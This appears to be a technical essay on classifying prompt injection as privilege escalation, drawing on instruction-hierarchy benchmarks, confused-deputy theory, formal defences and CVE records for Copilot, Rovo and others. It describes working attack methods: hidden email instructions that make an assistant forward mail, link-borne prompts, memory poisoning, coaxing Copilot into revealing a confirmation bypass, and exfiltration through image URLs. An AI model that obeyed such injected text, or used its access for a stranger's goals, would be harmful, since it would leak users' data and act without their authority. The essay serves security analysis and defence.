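| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score, but the tests came from fixed templates with a single user message, so they don't measure how well the model would resist an attacker who keeps adjusting the attack.

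Results also varied with the content of the lower-ranked instruction. Models resisted 94.0% of the time when a tool's output included an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, but only 45.9% of the time when the instruction was to change the language of the reply. Both instructions had the same rank, which suggests that models respond partly to how harmful an instruction looks and not just to its source, though the tests differ in other ways that may explain some of the gap. Sensitivity to harm is good for safety, but a privilege level applies regardless of harm, so a guest account on a computer can't change even a harmless system setting.

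Smaller models can do much worse. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tested models on identifying the language of a text, with and without a conflicting instruction. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 100.0% without the conflict to 0.6% with it, and Qwen3 4B's fell from 95.8% to 4.5%. Additional training raised Qwen's score with the conflict to 70.7%, but Llama's only to 15.2%.

Guo and colleagues' training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks as they went, the score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the trained model still failed about one time in eight. OpenAI has also measured how well its models follow the whole Model Spec, of which the chain of command is one part. GPT-4o scored 72%, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

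### Has the student escalated their privileges?

Suppose the maths tutor gives a student the answer. The attacker is the student, who was allowed to ask for hints but not to get answers. The developer set that rule, and only the model's training enforced it.

The case for calling this vertical escalation is that roles confer authority. OpenAI has published rules on who may do what, and under them only the developer may choose whether the tutor gives out answers. A student who gets the answer has in effect made the developer's choice, which resembles an ordinary user doing what only an administrator may do. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes the comparison further and maps the hierarchy onto a security lattice, an ordering of trust levels with rules about what may pass between them. It treats the rule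 that a tool's output must not override platform safety as a "no write up" rule, which in older systems stops a less trusted program from altering more trusted data.

The case against treating system, user and tool instructions as privilege levels is that a role marker is just more input to the model, and only changes how likely each response is. An attack doesn't change the student's account or which files and tools the model can reach. The application also gives developer messages no access that student messages lack.

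This objection is right about the mechanism, but that doesn't rule out elevation of privilege. The careless server's user kept the same account too, and Kohnfelder and Garg still counted that case as elevation of privilege. It mattered there what the server did for the user, so it matters here what the model's output can do. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a car salesbot has authority to offer the deals in a catalogue, and a user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell them a car for $1. If the bot agrees and its reply is only text on a screen, the user has gained very little, assuming the dealer can decline to honour it. But if the application turns the bot's offers into binding sales, the user has gained the dealer's power to set prices.

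Overriding a higher-ranked instruction is therefore unauthorized, whereas getting a model to swear may not be. The elevation is vertical because someone of higher rank did have the authority. Whether it is a security problem depends on what in the application relies on the model obeying those instructions. For the maths tutor, the label "elevation of privilege" is technically defensible but hardly worth using.

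### What a kernel does that a model doesn't

The ranking also falls short of a security boundary. To open a file, a program must send a request to the operating system's kernel, which checks its records of the program's account and the file's permissions. The wording of the request makes no difference, as with a website's administrator check.

In a language model, the network that reads a request also determines how much the request's rank counts, and the wording can affect the outcome. A file permission, by contrast, doesn't get stronger when an administrator words it more firmly. McCauley and colleagues found that wording matters for defence too. Models kept to a restriction in 78.3% of cases when the system prompt stated it plainly, and in 93.2% when the prompt added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it.

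So training hasn't really taken users out of "kernel mode". Their text still goes into the model, which has access to everything and has become better at refusing some of it. Wallace and colleagues expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and saw safeguards outside the model, such as asking the user to approve an action, as a complement to their method.

OpenAI does not promise that its models will always follow the ranking. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and acknowledges that production models do not yet fully follow it. Developers can therefore rely on the ranking to define who has authority, but not to prevent others from exercising it.

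The role label is the closest equivalent to an operating system's privilege records, because software outside the model assigns it. Guo and colleagues tested attacks that put a fake system message inside a lower-ranked one. Such an attack leaves the label unchanged, and if it works, it changes only how the model treats the text. But agent software can relabel low-ranked text as a higher-ranked message, as He, Chen and colleagues found in *When Context Gets Root* (2026), and this actually raises the text's level. "Privilege escalation" fits that case much better, since the fault lies in ordinary software that should have kept track of where the text came from.

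### Secrets and access rules in a system prompt

Many engineers advise developers never to put secrets in a system prompt or rely on the prompt for access control. Wallace and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yiming Zhang and Daphne Ippolito, *Prompts should not be seen as secrets*, as evidence that prompts are easy to extract even when they forbid it.

A model has to read its system prompt to follow it, so if the prompt contains a PIN and an order not to reveal it, the PIN is in the same context window as the attacker's text, and only the model's training keeps it out of the reply. After Guo and colleagues' training, GPT-5 Mini protected the password in 99% of attempts on one standard test, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100,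 this is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists a trick once will often resist it again, but attackers can switch to a different trick.

A system prompt might also set an access rule, such as discussing salaries only with managers, but the model can't reliably tell who is a manager from what the user types alone. The Model Spec notes that a model behind a developer's application can't even tell whether there is an end user distinct from the developer. An ordinary program can look up the user's account before it fetches the salary data.

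For example, the French security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support chatbot. El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, reports that the first 129 attempts all asked the chatbot to disclose something about itself, and all failed. The testers then stopped asking for information and demanded output in raw JSON. Attempt 131 produced the first leak. They eventually obtained the chatbot's internal structure, its tool calls, the output of its safety classifier and procedures written for support staff.

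The system prompt never leaked, so the chatbot would have passed the usual test, which is whether an attacker can extract the prompt. But its guardrail was an instruction in that prompt, and El Yadini concludes that such a guardrail checks the question and not the answer. The chatbot kept refusing direct questions while revealing much of the information that would have answered them.

In STRIDE, this is primarily information disclosure. It is also arguably vertical escalation, because someone using the customer chatbot read procedures meant for staff. The application had given the chatbot access to staff documents and relied on an instruction to keep them from customers, so the testers didn't need to get a staff account or make the model treat them as its developer.

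El Yadini considers output filtering the only reliable fix. A filter is at least a separate component, and it can remove a tool call or an internal document however the user phrased the request. For the staff procedures, a simpler precaution is also available: checking whether the user may read a document before passing it to the model. The user then can't extract a forbidden document by changing the output format, because the model never received it.

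## When injected instructions reach an agent's tools

Checking a user's permissions before fetching a document keeps out users who shouldn't see it. In indirect prompt injection, the user is allowed to read the documents, and the attacker is someone who wrote text that the agent reads while working for the user. If the agent can send mail or delete files, that text may cause actions its author had no right to take, even though every permission check gives the correct result. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, a term that predates language models by decades.

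### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had given the compiler a licence to write to files in the system directory so that it could record statistics there about its use.

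The same directory held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered the directory, and let the compiler overwrite the file.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write to other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff added the licence.

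The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. With the user's authority, the attempt to open the billing file would have failed. Hardy's remedy was a capability, in the sense of a token that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Instead of typing the output file's name, which anyone can do, the user would have to hand over a capability for it, and a user with no right to the billing file wouldn't have one.

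Hardy did not call this elevation of privilege, but others have since used the term for similar cases. Ji and colleagues describe the confused deputy as one of the two main forms of privilege escalation on Android phones. In their example, an app without permission to see the phone's location gets the location through the system's settings app. The first app's permissions don't change.

### An "inherently confusable deputy"

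The best-known application of this idea to language models is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that the comparison with SQL injection gives defenders false hope, because nobody can separate instructions from data as reliably in a model as in SQL. David C suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

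The word "inherently" matters because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy such as the compiler, but David C thinks they can't fully repair a model. They have to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. For an agent, the impact is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to its tools. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

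An agent can also mistake a stranger's instructions for its user's. Hardy's compiler used the wrong authority to write to a file, but it couldn't mistake the file name for a new task. Capabilities would let an agent specify whose authority it was using, but an agent that took the stranger's instructions as its user's would specify the user's authority.

### A stranger's email

Suppose Helen has a mail assistant that can read and search her messages and send mail from her account. A stranger emails her about a conference. The email ends with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last month's messages to the stranger's address.

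1. Helen asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail.
2. The assistant calls its reading tool, which puts the stranger's text into the context window.
3. The model treats the hidden instruction as part of its task and calls the forwarding tool.
4. The mail server checks the assistant's credentials, which Helen supplied, and sends the messages.
5. The assistant gives Helen her summary.

The server makes no mistake at step four. It has to establish whether the request carries Helen's authority, and it does.

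Let *A* be the actions that the stranger has authorization to take on Helen's mailbox, and *D* the actions that the assistant can take. *A* contains little more than sending her a message, while *D* includes reading, searching, sending and forwarding. If *f* is the forwarding of a month's mail to the stranger, then:

*f* ∈ *D*, but *f* ∉ *A*

The attack lets the stranger bring about *f*, which they could not do before, so they have gained the use of authority they never had. *D* is unchanged, so the assistant has gained no authority. People who apply the same definition will therefore find an elevation of privilege if they ask about the stranger, but not if they ask about the assistant.

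Writers on agent security have split along these lines. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls indirect injection a mechanism of "confused-deputy escalation", because the attacker initiates the action and the authority is the user's. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the confused deputy and privilege escalation as separate threats. It says of the confused deputy, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended", and applies "privilege escalation" when injected content makes an agent acquire or use permissions its task doesn't require. Helen's case fits both descriptions, because the assistant has permission to forward mail but doesn't need that permission to summarize the morning's messages.

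### Whose privilege should count?

It is better to look at the stranger's privilege than the assistant's, because the assistant's depends on how the developer arranged the software. An experiment by Ji and colleagues with AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which several agents broadcast messages to one another, helps show this. One agent controlled a smart lock. Another, from a third party, could only search the web, but it had a hidden system prompt with instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The lock agent unlocked the door. Ji and colleagues also found that an injection in retrieved content could make a benign search agent make the same request.

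Even someone who considers only the agents would find an escalation here, because the search agent caused an action it had no tool for. Now suppose that Helen's assistant consists of two agents, one that reads mail and another that sends it at the first agent's request. The stranger's email has the same effect as before, and the stranger gains just as much, but this time the reading agent has exceeded its permissions.

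Helen's case also has a real boundary. The mail server requires a login and checks it outside the model, and the stranger doesn't have one. The attack gets around this check by using software that is already logged in, much as the user of Kohnfelder and Garg's careless server did.

The server is a closer match for the assistant than Kohnfelder and Garg's careless administrator is. The assistant does fail in a similar way to the administrator, by trusting something it read. But Kohnfelder and Garg left the administrator out because software alone could not completely address the problem. The assistant is software, and its developer could have withheld the forwarding tool while it handled strangers' mail.

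Not every successful injection is an elevation of privilege. If Helen's secretary already has the right to forward her mail and plants the same instruction, *f* is in *A*. The secretary has deceived Helen's assistant and may have harmed Helen, but has gained no new power over her mailbox.

### Anything the task did not need

Ji and colleagues' own definition, *τ* ∉ *T_q*, depends on Helen's request rather than the stranger's rights, since *T_q* contains only the actions needed to fulfil the request. The definition covers tool calls and messages to other agents, but not the agent's ordinary reply to the user.

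Helen's request for a summary requires the assistant to read the morning's messages. Forwarding them is outside *T_q*, so it counts.

An action here includes its arguments, such as the address that mail goes to. A definition based only on which tools the agent used would miss an attack that Ji and colleagues carried out on CaMeL, a defence that fixes the sequence of tool calls from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. The attacker had added text containing a different ID to the message, so the agent made the right tool calls but gave the attacker access.

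Ji and colleagues call *T_q* "oracle-defined", meaning that they assume a source that already knows the right answer. Even with such a source, the right answer might be unclear. There may be more than one smallest set, since the assistant could find the morning's messages by searching for the date or by listing the inbox. An assistant that checks Helen's calendar before accepting an invitation for her may also have done more than the minimum, and the formula would then count a sensible precaution as privilege escalation.

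It also counts accidents. Suppose Helen asks the assistant to delete her drafts and it deletes her sent mail, with no attacker involved. That deletion is outside *T_q*, but nobody has gained anything. Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by separately assuming that agents escalate privileges only when adversarial input prompts them to.

The formula doesn't mention an attacker, so only that assumption limits it to attacks. The assumption is reasonable in a paper about defending against attackers, but it is a claim about how agents behave, and agents do make mistakes. Without it, the formula measures how far an agent has overreached, whatever the cause.

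### Everyone who influenced the action

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, propose a definition much closer to the comparison of *A* with *D*. They consider every principal, meaning a user or agent that can author information, whose information influenced an action. Let *I*(*e*, *a*) be the principals who influenced action *a* during execution *e*, and let *P_t*(*u*, *a*) mean that principal *u* has permission for that action at time *t*. The action escalates privilege if and only if:

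∃ *u* ∈ *I*(*e*, *a*) such that ¬*P_t*(*u*, *a*)

An action counts as elevation of privilege if even one person who influenced it had no permission for it. The forwarding counts because the stranger influenced it without permission. The secretary's attack doesn't count, and Buckley and Schroeder de Witt explicitly accept that adversaries may use authority they already hold. If only Helen's request influenced the accidental deletion, that doesn't count either, because she may delete her own mail, so no extra assumption about mistakes is needed.

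Their defence, also called Conflux, enforces the definition by allowing an action only if everyone recorded as having influenced it has permission. They give a short proof that the check must use information from outside the model. The proof compares two runs in which the agent receives the same request and the same document. In one run, the document's author has permission to perform the requested action. In the other, an attacker without that permission wrote the same words. A deterministic defence that uses only the text must make the same decision both times, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks the legitimate author. Telling the two runs apart requires a record of who wrote the document.

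The definition is very strict, though. Suppose Helen asks the assistant to answer a stranger's emailed question about the conference. The stranger's email influences the reply, but the stranger has no permission to send mail from Helen's account, so the definition, read literally, counts the reply as an escalation even though Helen requested it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's concept of delegation, in which someone with authority explicitly grants a limited part of it to someone else, could help. But they have specified it only for finite models and have not enabled it in the running system. They also acknowledge that cautious tracking can block legitimate tasks.

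Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, avoid this result by counting an action as the result of an indirect prompt injection only if the agent followed an instruction from an unauthorized source and the action fails to serve the user's objective. Helen's reply serves her objective, so it doesn't count. But somebody has to determine what her objective was and which text the agent followed, which is much the same difficulty as with *T_q*. Siu and colleagues assign these jobs to "oracle functions", which specify what a defence would need to know without claiming that anyone can build a perfect one.

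### Alignment bypass and capability abuse

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, approaches the term as a problem of record-keeping. The paper breaks an attack into seven components so that analysts can compare attacks with different wording. One component is the "carrier", the innocent-looking content around the instruction, and another is the "payload", the instruction that does the attacker's work. A third is privilege escalation, and McHugh observes that the literature uses this phrase for two different jobs:

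- **Alignment bypass** makes a model willing to do what it would otherwise refuse. An example is a prompt that has the model play a character with no restrictions.
- **Capability abuse** makes an agent use permissions it already holds for the attacker's purpose. It doesn't require getting past a refusal.

An attack may involve capability abuse, an alignment bypass, both or neither. The stranger's email is capability abuse, since forwarding messages is an ordinary task for a mail assistant. McHugh puts EchoLeak, a real attack on Microsoft's Copilot, mainly in the same category. If the stranger wanted the assistant to send threats from Helen's account, the model might refuse, so the email would also need an alignment bypass.

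McHugh's two labels are useful because they separate jailbreaks from the misuse of tools. Brodt and colleagues put both into one escalation stage, although few of their cases involved getting past a refusal.

Calling both of them privilege escalation is harder to justify. McHugh says that escalation changes what the model or agent is "willing or able to do", but capability abuse need not change either. Helen's assistant was already able to forward her mail, and would have been willing to if she had asked. The attack changes what the stranger can get done, which McHugh's description of escalation doesn't include.

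The labels also describe the purpose of a piece of text, whether or not it works. One of McHugh's examples is a malware sample containing an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report no malware. McHugh labels this a weak attempt at alignment bypass, although the instruction failed against the models that the security company Check Point tested. An analyst can therefore record "privilege escalation" even when nobody has gained a privilege.

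The line between capability abuse and alignment bypass is not always clear. In an authorized test of an account-management system, a message falsely claimed that an override was active and that the session was an approved diagnostic. It then asked an agent to look up a customer, with an SQL injection in place of the customer's number. McHugh classes the false claims as capability abuse because they persuade the agent that an unusual use of its tool is within its remit. Another analyst might class them as an alignment bypass because they overcome the agent's reluctance. McHugh offers rules to reduce such disagreements but does not measure how often analysts agree.

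### Four cases

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see by applying each one to the four cases below. In the first, a user gets a napalm recipe from a chatbot without tools. In the second, hidden text in the stranger's email makes the assistant falsely tell Helen that her afternoon meeting is cancelled. The other two are the forwarded mail and the accidental deletion.

| Case | Does an attacker gain an action outside *A*? | Ji and colleagues: was the action outside *T_q*? | Buckley and Schroeder de Witt: did anyone without permission influence it? | McHugh's label |
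|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbroken chat answer | No, if the refusal applies to all users | No, because there was no tool call | No, unless access rules cover the answer | Alignment bypass |
| Injected false summary | Marginally | No, because a summary is a reply | Only if showing a summary requires permission | Probably neither |
| Injected mail forwarding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Capability abuse |
| Unprompted wrong deletion | No, there is no attacker | Yes by the formula, no by the assumption | No, because Helen may delete her mail | None, because there is no attack text |

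All four approaches count the forwarded mail, and it is the only case on which they clearly agree.

The false summary is the hardest to classify. Ji and colleagues' formula covers tool calls and messages between agents but not replies to the user, so under it a false summary can't be an escalation, however much damage it does. McHugh's rules don't clearly apply because the injected text doesn't overcome a refusal or direct a tool, although judging by the label for the malware sample, McHugh might call it an alignment bypass.

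The stranger could have lied to Helen in the email itself, but the attack lets them put the lie into a summary that she trusts. In STRIDE, that is closer to tampering than to elevation of privilege. One could still call it elevation, since the stranger had no authority to instruct the assistant, but as with the maths tutor, the label adds little.

Prompt injection gives an attacker more power if another program acts on the model's reply. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate for interview. If a person reads the score and decides, the candidate has misled that person, but if the system books interviews automatically, the candidate has used the recruiter's power to choose who gets one.

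### What to do about it

Training and filters are the natural response to an alignment bypass, and they also help against injections. But David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can keep rephrasing an instruction. If the problem is capability abuse, it makes more sense to limit what an agent can do once an injection succeeds.

The simplest limit is to make *D* smaller. For example, an assistant that only summarizes mail doesn't need a forwarding tool. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security company NCC Group, recommends treating language models as potential threat actors and denying them any asset that an attacker shouldn't reach. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) finds that broad or long-lived permissions make the confused deputy problem worse.

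A general assistant does need one sometimes, so its permissions have to vary. David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison, who popularized the term "prompt injection", and Baibhav Bista. Under it, once the stranger's email is in the context window, the assistant could take only actions in both *D* and *A*, which rules out forwarding. The order of work then matters, because an agent can sometimes finish a user's task safely by acting before it reads the untrusted text, as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out.

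The assistant could also ask Helen before forwarding anything. This leaves the decision with the person who holds the authority, but it works only if the request shows her what the assistant will send and to whom, and if she reads it instead of switching on automatic approval. Under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's rule, her approval still would not be enough, because they treat consent as a separate check that cannot supply a missing permission.

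Tracking where data came from addresses the stranger's gain most directly, because it shows whose permissions to check, but it can also block legitimate work. In the homeowner's request, the daughter's message supplies her ID. If she wrote it as a guest with no right to grant access, a rule that requires permission from everyone involved would block her father's honest request along with the attack. Hardy's remedy suggests having the father pick his daughter from a list of known people. His choice would both identify her and carry his authority, so the agent wouldn't have to take an ID from a message.

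### How well SEAgent works

Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, builds a graph of how information has moved between users, agents, tools and databases during a request, and compares the graph with a set of rules. Each tool has labels for properties such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its output may contain unfiltered outside content. SEAgent does not determine *T_q*, although Ji and colleagues use *T_q* to define escalation.

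One SEAgent rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside content to a tool that takes a moderately or highly sensitive action. A second blocks paths from highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. In practice, it uses where data came from as a proxy for what the task needed.

With suitable labels, either rule would stop the stranger's attack. Without an exception, either might also stop Helen's assistant from forwarding an invoice to her accountant when Helen had asked it to.

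Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They compared it with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that runs each tool in its own compartment. These are the rates at which attacks succeeded:

| Test | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, overall | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, harmful tool calls | 7.19–21.76% | 0% | 0% |
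| InjecAgent, data theft | 43.32–46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in a poisoned database | 49.67–80.00% | 3.27–54.55% | 0% |

The ranges cover different kinds of harm and, for IsolateGPT in the last row, different places where the poisoned text entered the system.

The 0% success rate is impressive, but it covers only some of the attacks in the paper's definition. Ji and colleagues did not test direct injection by malicious users, arguing that SEAgent's separation of users already deals with it. Their evidence for attacks between agents is a case study of the search agent and the smart lock. They also wrote the rules with these kinds of attack in mind.

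SEAgent's effect on ordinary work varied. In one set of harmless tasks, it raised no false alarms when a task needed one or two tools, and had a 5.13% false-alarm rate when a task needed three or more. That test left out the component that carries information from one request to the next. With the component on, SEAgent got 50.00% of tool calls right on two-tool tasks, compared with 74.39% for the undefended agent, but it did slightly better than the undefended agent on one-tool tasks and clearly better on those with three or more. Ji and colleagues did not report false alarms for that version, and their usability tests with several agents did not enforce the security rules.

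Conflux has less experimental support so far. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that it prevents escalation if, among other conditions, its record of who influenced the model is accurate. In their AgentDojo runs, the agent only read data, so the results don't show whether Conflux would stop an agent from forwarding mail.

SEAgent depends on accurate labels too. A language model proposed the labels, people corrected them, and they stay fixed while the agent runs. Both false alarms occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. This would remove the false alarms, but it would also let through an instruction someone had added to a Wikipedia article.

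## How published cases were labelled

Security researchers have carried out attacks much like the one on Helen's mailbox against commercial assistants. When a vendor confirms such a flaw, it may publish a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's records classify a flaw in three ways:

- The impact label, which is part of the title, names what an attacker could achieve, such as "Information Disclosure" or "Elevation of Privilege".
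- The weakness class names the kind of fault, using a number from another public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). CWE-77, for example, is command injection.
- The severity score runs from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It combines ratings of how hard the attack is and how much it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Microsoft issues the CVE numbers for its own products, so the labels are its own judgments. They differ slightly from the six STRIDE categories because Microsoft also uses "Remote Code Execution" and "Security Feature Bypass". Shostack's chart gave a remote internet user running commands as an example of elevation of privilege, but that would probably be labelled remote code execution in a CVE record.

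### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organization's mail and documents. The attacker only had to send an email to a Copilot user. According to McHugh, the long email repeated its instructions under headings on many topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. The instructions made Copilot put data from its context window into the web address of an image. The request for the image then reached the attacker through a Microsoft Teams service that the page's security settings trusted.

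Copilot disclosed data that it already had permission to read but the sender did not. According to the security company Field Effect, the exposed data could include chat histories, documents and files on SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and there was no evidence of real attacks.

The researchers who discovered EchoLeak classified it as an "LLM Scope Violation", their new term for flaws that make a model leak privileged internal data without the user's intent. That term describes the boundary that was crossed, while Microsoft's name for the flaw describes the outcome. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a public database's copy of the official record, has "Information Disclosure" in its title and "Ai command injection" in its description.

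The record also has two severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs. Microsoft rated the harm to integrity as low and the NVD rated it as none, which accounts for 0.7 of the gap under the CVSS formula. The other 1.1 comes from scope, which Microsoft rated "changed" and the NVD rated "unchanged". Scope is changed if a flaw in one component affects resources that a different security authority controls, so it is the CVSS rating most closely related to boundaries.

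### Three attacks that begin with a link

The security company Varonis found three attacks on Copilot in which the victim only has to click a link. *Reprompt* describes one against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. The link leads to a genuine Microsoft address and contains a prompt, which Copilot runs as if the victim had typed it. The prompt runs in the victim's logged-in session, so the attacker doesn't need an account. The session stays valid after the victim closes the chat.

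Copilot had two safeguards against sending data out. It usually wouldn't open a web address without a valid reason, and it might remove sensitive data from what it sent. A misleading request got past the first. The second covered only the initial web request, so later ones got through. The attacker's server could then use what it had already received to request more data, including the victim's location and a summary of their last conversation.

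In McHugh's terms, this was an alignment bypass, because the misleading request overcame Copilot's tendency to refuse, and also capability abuse, because the rest of the attack used access that the session already had. TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported that Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026. Varonis names no CVE record for it.

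SearchLeak used a similar link against the enterprise version of Copilot. Taler's *SearchLeak* (2026) lists emails, meeting details and multi-factor authentication codes (the one-time codes people enter after a password) among the data the attack could steal. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Microsoft described the flaw as a command injection that could disclose information, and fixed it on its servers. The Next Web reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical on its own scale, although its CVSS score was 6.5, which is medium.

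The one-time codes are an example of how STRIDE's categories overlap. Stealing a code is information disclosure, but a thief who also has the password may be able to log in as the victim. The thief would then have another user's rights, which Microsoft's Windows rules count as elevation of privilege.

The last of the three, CoSnitch, affected Copilot Personal. Copilot was supposed to wait for the user's confirmation before running a prompt from a link. According to Xakep's *Уязвимости в Microsoft Copilot позволяли извлекать данные из подключенных приложений* (2026), Varonis' researchers kept asking Copilot why it couldn't run such a prompt automatically, and its answers eventually included an undocumented setting that skipped the confirmation. One click on a link could then run an attacker's prompt. If the victim had connected services such as Gmail or Google Drive to Copilot, the prompt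 could collect data from them and send it out.

CoSnitch also included a way to poison Copilot's permanent memory. When Copilot summarized a web page that an attacker had prepared, it could store the attacker's instructions and follow them in later conversations. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* quotes Varonis' warning that the instructions remained after password changes and after the victim's sessions ended.

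Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025. Microsoft took its first protective measures in February 2026 and completed the fix on August 18. Microsoft's advisory covers the whole chain in a single entry labelled "Information Disclosure".

Xakep reports that, according to the researchers, the attack gave Copilot no new permissions. IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo* adds that the connected services received requests from a properly authorized identity. Those services worked correctly, as Helen's mail server did.

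The attacker's text also gains rank in these attacks. Instructions in an email or on a web page should reach the model as tool output, which has no authority under OpenAI's ranking. A prompt from a link arrives as the user's own message, so even a model that followed such a ranking perfectly would have reason to obey it. The website is at fault for accepting the message without checking that the user meant to send it. This gain in rank resembles the relabelling that He and colleagues found in agent software, and the term "elevation of privilege" fits it better than it fits an injection that leaves the text's rank unchanged. The flaw is also easier to fix, because a developer can make the website ask for confirmation without retraining the model.

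### Code execution in GitHub Copilot

CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and in Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment. The attacker needs no privileges, but the victim has to take some action. The attacker's code then runs on the developer's computer, where it may be able to reach whatever the developer can. *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the affected versions of Visual Studio 2022 as 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12.

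MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* classifies the weakness as command injection and has a score of 7.8. The official description doesn't mention prompts. The only link to prompt injection is in the references that Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces, which include a blog post on remote code execution in GitHub Copilot "via prompt injection".

The word "remote" in the title can be confusing, because STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) lists the attack vector as local. CVSS also uses "local" for attacks in which a distant attacker gets the victim to open a malicious file on their own machine. The attack lets someone who had no access to the developer's computer run code on it, so it is close to Shostack's example of elevation of privilege, though Microsoft labelled it differently.

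### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an AI agent from Atlassian that works across products including Jira, for tracking tasks, and Confluence, for shared documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who uploads a file containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo searches the tickets and documents, adds their contents to the attacker's web address, and opens the address without asking for approval. A user who returns to the chat later sees only the suggested changes to the tickets.

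The attacker starts with only a file that somebody might upload, and uses Rovo's permission to read company data and open web pages. That much is the same as EchoLeak, but PromptArmor found that the attack also worked when an organization had switched off web search for everyone, because the setting left the tool for opening search results in place. An administrator who switched off web search may well have believed that Rovo could no longer contact outside websites. The attack therefore depended partly on an ability that the organization might have meant to remove, which is a more ordinary failure of access control.

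PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on May 23. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but had sent nothing further when PromptArmor published the flaws more than two months later. Rovo was still vulnerable at that point. PromptArmor mentions no CVE record in its account.

| Case | What the attacker starts with | Impact label | Weakness class | CVSS score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
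| EchoLeak | Ability to send an email | Information disclosure | CWE-74, injection | 9.3 (NVD: 7.5) | On Microsoft's servers, May 2025 |
| CVE-2025-53773 | No privileges | Remote code execution | CWE-77, command injection | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12 |
| Reprompt | Ability to send a link | No CVE named | – | – | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Ability to send a link | Information disclosure | Command injection | 6.5 | On Microsoft's servers |
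| CoSnitch | Ability to send a link | Information disclosure | CWE-77, command injection | 8.8 | Completed August 18, 2026 |
| Rovo | A file that a user uploads | No CVE named | – | – | None at publication |

### Do the labels name the effect?

Microsoft consistently describes a vulnerability as a fault that allows an attacker to achieve something. In EchoLeak's description, AI command injection allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information. The weakness class comes from the fault, and the impact label comes from what the attacker achieves. Prompt injection is part of the fault, so it wouldn't appear in the impact label whatever Microsoft thought about privileges.

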